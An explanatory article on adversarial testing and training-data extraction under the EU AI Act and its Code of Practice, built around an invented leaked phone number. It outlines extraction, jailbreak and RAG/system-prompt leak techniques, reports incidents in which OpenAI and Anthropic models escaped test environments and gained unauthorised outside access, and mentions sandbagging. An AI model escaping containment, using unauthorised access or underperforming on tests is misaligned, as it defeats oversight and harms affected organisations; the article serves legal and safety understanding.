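# Adversarial testing of generative AI under the EU AI Act and the extraction of training data

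## What do adversarial testing and training-data extraction mean?

Adversarial testing means trying to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. Training-data extraction is one failure that such a test can look for, and means recovering text, images or personal details from the material used to train the model. European Union law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, and security researchers have shown that extraction works on real models. Both terms have looser and stricter uses, which causes some of the confusion about what the law requires.

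In an invented example, Ilse Varga posted on a gardening forum: "Tomato seedlings to give away, call Ilse Varga on 555 0142." A web crawler, a program that copies pages from the internet, collected the post. A developer then included it in the training data of a large language model, a text-generating AI model of the kind used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### From a forum post to a set of parameters

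A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Ilse's telephone number might become the three tokens "555", "01" and "42". The model performs a long series of calculations whose result depends on its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A large model has billions of parameters, most of which are also called weights.

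During training, the model receives the tokens up to some point in a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, describes the training cycle. A loss function measures the error in the prediction, a backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to that error, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times.

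The usual loss for next-token prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "42" after "call Ilse Varga on 555 01", and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. At 84% the loss would be about 0.17, so training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability. Training treats a stranger's telephone number, which nobody wanted the model to learn, the same way as English grammar, which the developer does want it to learn. A text that appears only once often leaves too faint a trace to recover. But *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that had gone through a second round of training, extraction rose steeply as texts were repeated, though the number of repetitions at which the rise began varied considerably between models.

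The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers train a model. The first is curation, when teams clean the raw data, remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful or private material. A good filter for telephone numbers would have prevented Ilse's case at this stage. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond appropriately. Fine-tuning then trains it further on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example answers that people have written or ratings of the model's own answers.

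Fine-tuning affects extraction in two ways. The fine-tuning data may itself contain personal data, for instance when a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails. Developers also use fine-tuning to train a chatbot to decline certain requests, including requests for private details. That training makes some outputs less likely, but it does not by itself remove Ilse's number from the parameters.

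### Sampling

When someone types a prompt, the model produces a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Writing zᵢ for the score of token i, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Take a toy vocabulary in which only three tokens could follow "555 01": "42" with a score of 5, "17" with 3 and "88" with 2. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2 they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

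Barberá describes the pick as a choice of the most probable token. This is a simplification, because chatbots commonly draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A single clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model won't output the text a tester is looking for. If the full number has a 1% chance of appearing in reply to a prompt, one attempt will almost certainly miss it, while 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

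### Who can see what

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. For example, a garden centre is a deployer if its website has a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The deployer typically reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, while the public sees only the chat window. But if the provider has released an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters.

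| Who | Generated text | Token probabilities | Parameters | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer using an API | Yes | Sometimes | No, though some APIs allow fine-tuning | No |
| Member of the public in a chat window | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Anyone with an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Security researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the model "white-box", one with almost none "black-box", and anything in between "grey-box". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add that even query access alone varies. Some services let the user change the temperature or return token probabilities with the text, and others do neither.

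Each higher grade of access makes Ilse's number easier to extract. Someone with only the chat window has to wait for the model to print it. Someone with token probabilities can feed in candidate numbers and rank them by the probability the model assigns to each, even if the model never prints the right one. Someone who holds the parameters can also inspect the model's internal calculations or fine-tune it to stop refusing.

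Language models also invent telephone numbers, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model may attach a real detail to the wrong person. The provider can search its training data for "555 0142" to check whether the number was memorised or made up, but an outsider who has never seen the forum post cannot easily tell. Outside evaluators face a milder form of the same difficulty. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement* that a third party may be able to observe a model's internal activity without being allowed to change its weights, or may only be able to observe the public product. A test report is therefore incomplete if it omits the testers' level of access.

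### Four words for testing

Benchmark evaluation is the most structured kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes benchmarks as standardised, replicable, usually automated, and suited to comparison across models and over time. A benchmark for training-data leakage might give a model the opening words of a thousand forum posts and use a script to count how many the model completes correctly.

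Red-teaming is less predictable. According to *AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI security, the practice began in military exercises and came to mean a simulated attack on a system in cybersecurity. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined AI red-teaming as an organised search for weak points, often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The Frontier Model Forum stresses the interaction between tester and model. A red-teamer who asks for Ilse's number and is refused will try something else, such as posing as her cousin, switching to Hungarian, or pasting in the top of the forum page and asking the model to continue it. The tester may be a specialist or a member of the public, and *Reality Check* (2025) notes that the public can find failures across cultures and languages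 that experts would not anticipate. Testing can also be automated, usually with one model writing the attacks, the target model answering, and a third model judging the results.

In the ordinary security sense, a penetration test targets computers and networks. Authorised testers might break into the server that stores the training files and copy Ilse's post without prompting the model. That would be a serious finding, but it would not show what the model has memorised.

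Adversarial testing is best understood as the broader term, with red-teaming as one method among several. Running a fixed list of attack prompts from a script is adversarial testing, but few would call it red-teaming. Usage is unsettled, though. *AVISE* treats the two terms as equivalent when it describes the AI Act, while the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* presents adversarial testing as one approach to red-teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated methods have made red-teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming.

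A regulator or customer therefore learns very little from the label alone. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a comparison of AI and cybersecurity practice which found that most red-teaming of generative AI concentrates on getting models to break their own content rules. A provider could truthfully announce months of red-teaming without ever having looked for Ilse's number.

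### Four things an attacker might want

Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get round the restrictions on what a model may produce. Someone who gets the garden centre's chatbot to write a threatening letter to Ilse has jailbroken it, even if no private information has leaked. If the chatbot refuses to give out telephone numbers, though, an attacker may need to jailbreak it to extract them.

Model extraction targets the model itself. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues sent carefully designed queries to commercial models and were able to work out the size of an internal layer and recover one component of the parameters. The immediate harm is to the provider, whose trade secrets are exposed. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses "model extraction" for the recovery of training data, because the data come out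 of the model. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, since the two kinds of extraction harm different people.

Other leaks involve information that the model received after training. A deployer usually gives a chatbot standing instructions, called the system prompt, and often connects it to a database so that software can fetch relevant documents and give them to the model with each question. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose Ilse has ordered compost and her number is in the garden centre's customer records. An attacker may get the chatbot to print her number simply by asking for the rows it has just retrieved. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) lists other routes into connected databases, including hidden instructions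 to the model and attacks that use AI agents.

The garden centre can stop the chatbot from leaking Ilse's record by deleting the record or preventing the chatbot from retrieving it. But if the forum deletes her post, this does not change a model that has already trained on it.

Training-data extraction concerns what a model's parameters hold. *Retracing the Past* (2025) defines a piece of training text y as extractably memorised by a model M if an adversary without direct access to the training data can construct a prompt p for which M(p) = y, meaning that the model reproduces y exactly. Without the condition about access, someone who already had the number could ask the model to repeat it and count that as a success. Exact reproduction is a demanding standard. A model that printed "555-0142", with a hyphen, would not meet it, even though the output would reveal Ilse's number. Some researchers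 use measures of approximate similarity instead.

The simplest technique is to prompt the model with the words that came before the secret in its training data. Because the model continues text, "Tomato seedlings to give away, call Ilse Varga on" may be enough to get it to produce her number, and attackers who know more of the original generally recover more of it. A leak can also happen without an attacker, since a user who asks for a sample advertisement for seedlings might receive Ilse's number in it. Researchers call any output of memorised text regurgitation, whether or not anyone sought it. Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to establish only whether her post was in the training data. This could matter a great deal if the post was on a forum for people with a particular illness, though it hardly matters for a post about tomatoes.

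### Two bodies of law

Two EU laws bear on Ilse's number, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act regulates AI as a product on the European market and aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Its *Article 55* requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The GDPR protects individuals whenever an organisation handles information about an identified or identifiable living person, which plainly includes a name beside a telephone number. When the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, it restated that data protection law applies to personal data that organisations process in connection with the Act, and that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected,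 apart from two specific articles. The GDPR can therefore apply to one leaked telephone number in a model of any size, including models that fall outside the AI Act's testing duty because they don't pose systemic risk.

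## Which providers must test their models under the AI Act, and who enforces it?

The AI Act regulates AI systems, the finished products that people use, separately from the models inside them, and it contains no testing duty for "generative AI" as such. It sets four levels of risk for systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A garden centre's customer-service chatbot would normally be limited-risk. Users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, but neither rule requires anyone to attack the chatbot to see what information it reveals. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must meet the robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

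The duty to test adversarially is in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Recital 99, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives large generative models as a typical example of these, so the chapter covers the models behind nearly all well-known chatbots. However, only some providers of general-purpose models have to test them.

### Two tiers of model

A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other developers can build it into many different products. In July 2025 the Commission's guidelines added a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even above that figure, because it does one narrow job.

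Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can ask to see, and it must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The technical documentation has to cover the testing process and the results of evaluations, but Article 53 does not require adversarial testing.

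That requirement applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a model this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capabilities are hard to measure and open to dispute, the Act presumes a model has them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

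The Commission can also designate a model that stays below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, the quality of its training data and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

| Model | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | Adversarial testing |
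|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, proprietary | Yes | Yes | No |
| General-purpose, free and open-source | No | Yes | No |
| General-purpose with systemic risk, any licence | Yes, with extra detail on testing | Yes | Yes |

### A worked example of the threshold

A common approximation for the computation that goes into training a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. In a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, N counts only that fraction.

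Pre-training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10% below the threshold of 10²⁵. The provider then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to generate synthetic training text and fine-tune the model. Both count under Recital 111 because they are meant to improve the model before release. They bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the provider must test the model adversarially.

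Computation is a rough proxy for capability, and nobody designed the threshold to predict leakage. If the provider had stopped training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the model could still have memorised Ilse Varga's telephone number from her forum post. It might have been more likely to reveal the number than a much larger model if its training data contained forty copies of the post and the larger model's contained only one.

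### Open weights and modified models

Publishing a model's parameters does not remove the testing duty. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to downstream companies, but only if the model has no systemic risk and its licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to ask for permission, so a model with published parameters may not count as open-source under the Act.

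Testing before release is more important for open-weight models, because the provider cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A recall order would stop the provider from distributing the model but achieve little else.

A company that changes someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original, which for the model above is 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose the garden centre fine-tunes that model on 50 million tokens of customer emails. By the same formula, this takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The garden centre therefore has no duty under the AI Act to test the result adversarially. The original provider has that duty, but it tested the model before it was trained on the emails. This leaves a gap, because a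 company's own correspondence is the sort of fine-tuning data an attacker would want, and any pressure to test for leaks from it has to come from data protection law.

### Article 55, phrase by phrase

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act contains the whole testing duty. The provider must evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This evaluation must include "conducting and documenting" adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

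"Standardised protocols" suggests a procedure that a second team could repeat with the same prompts, settings and scoring. Benchmarks fit this description easily, but red-teaming fits it less well because much of its value comes from improvisation. A protocol can still specify who tests, for how long, with what access and how they record their attempts. The Act does not name a protocol, but it provides for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the Code of Practice. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

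The "state of the art" requirement changes over time. A provider that ran its 2024 test suite unchanged in 2026 would struggle to meet it, particularly if researchers had since published attacks that the suite leaves out. The Act does not specify whether the phrase refers to the best method in the research literature or to what competent providers ordinarily do, and the two can differ greatly.

"Conducting and documenting" creates two obligations, so a provider is in breach if it tests thoroughly but keeps no record, or if it produces a polished report on a test it barely carried out. The provider must also test "the model". Many chatbots have filters outside the model that block certain outputs, so testing only through the public chat window may reveal more about the filters than about what the model's parameters contain.

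The last phrase matters most for extraction because it limits the purpose of adversarial testing under Article 55 to finding and reducing systemic risks. The leak of one telephone number falls far short of the scale and market impact that the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. The Commission and a provider could disagree about whether a weakness that let anyone extract millions of telephone numbers is a systemic risk, and the text of Article 55 would not settle the dispute. The word "mitigating" means that the provider must also act on what it finds.

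The AI Act's recitals help to interpret its articles but are not binding by themselves. Under *Recital 114*, as published by the European Commission, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Adversarial testing may, as appropriate, be internal or independent and external. A provider can therefore use its own staff, and nothing in Article 55 gives outsiders a right to test. Providers should also assess risks continuously over the model's life, so one round of tests before launch would not be enough.

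The duty to test a model before release is in tension with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The two can be reconciled for a model that is eventually released, because the provider must be able to show on the day of release that it carried out the tests, and so in effect has to test during development. They are harder to reconcile for a model that causes damage during testing or that its developer never releases.

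### What the provider has to write down

Annex XI sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. Its first part applies to all general-purpose models except the exempt open-source ones, and covers items including the architecture, the number of parameters, the computation and energy used in training, and the training data. The provider must describe where the data came from and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. This information helps anyone assessing leakage, because duplicates and private details are removed during cleaning and filtering.

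The second part applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategy and results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. The provider may use publicly available protocols or other methods. "Where applicable", it must also describe in detail the measures it took for internal or external adversarial testing, for which the Act gives red-teaming as an example, and any adaptation of the model through alignment and fine-tuning. Another item covers the system architecture, or how the software components fit together.

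A provider could fill in every item and still leave a reader unsure how thorough the testing was. Neither Article 55 nor Annex XI defines adversarial testing. They set no number of attempts, minimum level of access, qualifications for testers or failure rate above which a provider must hold a model back, nor do they require a list of the attacks that testers considered but left out. These omissions matter a good deal for extraction, because sending one prompt through a chat window and sending a million prompts with access to token probabilities both count as adversarial testing, though the results are hardly comparable.

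The public will rarely be able to judge a provider's testing, because Article 55 places the information that authorities obtain, including trade secrets, under confidentiality rules. Neither Ilse nor the garden centre can demand to read the file, so they see only what the provider chooses to publish.

### Duties from 2025, powers from 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. During that year the AI Office could engage with providers informally, and since then it has been able to compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office used the year to support providers, receive information from them and hold what it called technical compliance dialogues.

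Providers of models released since 2 August 2025 have to meet Article 55 from the start. Providers of models that were already on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, even though older models are not necessarily safer from extraction.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, acting through the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also supervises AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model, along with those inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other AI systems, which would include the garden centre's chatbot if it runs on another company's model. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, but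 only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The complaint channels follow the same split between systems and models. Members of the public can use an online tool to report the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider through a separate channel, and people who work with providers can report possible violations through a whistleblower tool.

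### From a request to a recall

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. If a provider writes only that it did "months of red-teaming", for example, the AI Office could ask which attacks the red-teamers tried, what access they had and what the provider changed afterwards.

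If the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Evaluators are therefore not limited to the chat interface and could in principle run tests that the provider left out.

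Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the second of which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. The power to request compliance does not mention Article 55, so an order simply to repeat a poor adversarial test would need another basis, although the prospect of a fine might also lead the provider to repeat it. A structured dialogue normally comes first (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in it binding.

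Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with more than €500 million in turnover, so one with €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. A provider with €100 million in turnover risks up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Before fining a provider, the Commission must hear it and find that it acted intentionally or negligently.

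The Commission can fine a provider not only for poor testing but also for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a corrective measure. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, stresses that refusing an information request is enough on its own for a fine and that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. A provider with a weak testing record therefore has good reason to admit the weakness when the Commission asks.

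### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers in August 2026. Accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, gives it as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and other accounts support him. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the first requests had gone out that week. A spokesman said the same day that there were more than 30 recipients, in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026).

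The summary of Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August as the date the Commission sent the requests, but the article itself gives it as the date Virkkunen confirmed them. That was a Saturday, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend. The Commission therefore almost certainly sent the requests on or about 24 August, and 29 August is probably the date of the post. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests again on 1 September.

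According to Euractiv, the letters to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and security. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

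Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how the developers protect their models against theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about access bears directly on the quality of adversarial testing. Stealing a model is different from extracting its training data, and Virkkunen's account does not mention extraction. The questions in the copyright letters are about what data went into the models, not what an attacker could extract.

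According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv describes a two-step procedure in which the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and a company that ignores the second faces a fine. The title would fit that procedure and suggests that the letters were a fairly gentle first step, although companies were legally required to answer them.

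The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* similarly reports 40 people working on AI safety. The Scientific Panel adds 60 members, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. Even with this help, a few dozen officials cannot repeat the adversarial tests of every advanced model and will have to rely mostly on what providers report about their own tests. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

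### OpenAI and Anthropic

Enforcement has gone furthest in response to two incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said the same month that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

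Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates those requests to October. Huxiu lists both companies among the August recipients, but this is doubtful. The Commission did not publish the names, and Virkkunen told Euractiv at the time that it had not sent requests to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not fined either company or opened a formal proceeding against them. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. In September another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, but there is no sign that it is preparing to do so.

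People disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. Lawyers who doubt that it does cite the research exemption and note that both incidents happened during testing. Huxiu similarly argues from the Act's definitions that the duties apply to a provider that places a model on the market, and a model still in the laboratory has not been placed there. However, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) supports their view, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Their case would be stronger still if any of the models involved was already on sale in the EU when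 it escaped.

The outcome will affect ordinary adversarial testing too. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the AI Office can judge a provider's early tests only from the documents it receives once the model is on the market. If the exemption is narrower, the office could ask how a test is going while there is still time to change the model.

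## What does the Code of Practice ask of an adversarial test?

Article 55 requires adversarial testing but gives few details on how to do it. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies many of the missing details. Of its three chapters (Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security), only the last covers adversarial testing, and it concerns only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions.

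### A voluntary code

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission maintains that it adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Code gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

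However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states at the outset that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore agree that a signatory had carried out every measure and still find that its testing fell short of Article 55. The Act attaches a "presumption of conformity" to harmonised standards, and the Code's text does not offer one, so CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing when it uses that term. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risks, publishes with the text, the experts who chaired the drafting describe the chapter more modestly as "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations.

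Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Commission also considers a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The AI Office undertook to treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

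### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not show which smaller companies took on the Safety and Security chapter, which is optional for a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive. TechInformed noted that the early list had no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list.

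In practice, even a company that refuses to sign the Code has to measure its testing against it. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same duty to test as Google. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. A company that has not signed can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. In Mätzler's view, the requests of August 2026 show that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. The think tank interface describes the Code as more or less a compliance manual that reveals how the Commission will probably interpret the Act.

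### From a list of risks to a release

If the provider of the hypothetical model from the threshold example has signed the chapter, it writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and must approve it at least two weeks before release. During training, the provider runs lighter evaluations at points it has fixed in advance, such as when training reaches certain amounts of computation. Automated tests are enough at this stage.

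The provider must complete at least one full assessment before releasing the model. It first lists risks that could be systemic. It compiles much of this list itself, but must always include four specified risks, one of which is help with large-scale cyberattacks. The provider then writes scenarios for each risk. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write a program that exploits it. The provider gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how the scenario could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

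Adversarial testing is part of the evaluation step. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and that suit both the model and the risk. They must include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do, so a fixed script of attack prompts is not enough by itself. The measure lists red-teaming and other adversarial methods only as examples, alongside benchmarks, simulations and "human uplift" studies, which test how much better people perform a harmful task with the model's help. Measure 3.2 alone would therefore let a signatory choose other methods, but Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing.

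The provider then compares the results with the risk tiers in its Framework. A tier is a measurable level of capability, and at least one tier must lie above what the model can do now. In the hospital example, a tier might be the ability to break into well-protected software without help from an expert. The provider must leave a safety margin, since its testers may have missed something and attackers may get round its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

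These requirements apply only to risks that the provider has identified as systemic. The chapter therefore obliges the provider to run an extraction test only if those risks include large-scale leakage of personal data, and the test then has to meet the same standard as the test for cyberattacks.

### Beyond best practice

The Act does not define "state of the art", but the Code's glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks, so a signatory cannot defend its red-teaming by showing that its competitors do the same.

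A material improvement in the methods for evaluating models can also be a reason to update the assessment of a model that is already on sale. A new extraction attack might therefore require a provider that had put leakage on its list to test again, even though the model had not changed.

Samwald and colleagues accept a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Many measures also require only what is "appropriate". The glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the method is best practice, state of the art or something newer, and these three levels demand quite different amounts of effort.

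### Rigour, elicitation and safeguards

Appendix 3 contains the detailed requirements for evaluations in the full assessment. Under Appendix 3.1 these must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is correct for the conditions of the test. The glossary's examples include large enough samples, repeated runs, checks on how people labelled the outputs, and keeping test questions out of the training data. Sample size matters a great deal when the tester finds nothing. Suppose a red-teamer asks a model for Ilse Varga's telephone number *n* times, independently, and never gets it. The 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is

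p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 14% for 20 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. Twenty refusals are therefore compatible with a leak that an attacker could find in a few minutes.

External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A provider can support it by recording how the test environment differed from real use, for instance that the public version has web search but the testers' version did not. Reproducibility means that someone with the same data, code and settings would get consistent results. For red-teaming, a provider can save each conversation along with the model version and settings, so a second team can replay the prompts and compare how often they succeed.

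Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. A test can understate a risk if the testers use weak prompts or too little computation, or if the model recognises the test and deliberately performs badly (sandbagging). Signatories must use techniques that are at least state of the art to minimise both problems. The Code's examples include better prompts, fine-tuning, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps).

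At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and test the model as people will use it, including with its tools. If the criminal group in the hospital scenario could fine-tune the model, testers who only type into a chat window do not meet the requirement. The Code gives no figures for such attackers, but for the theft of models it describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, which shows the sort of adversary its drafters had in mind.

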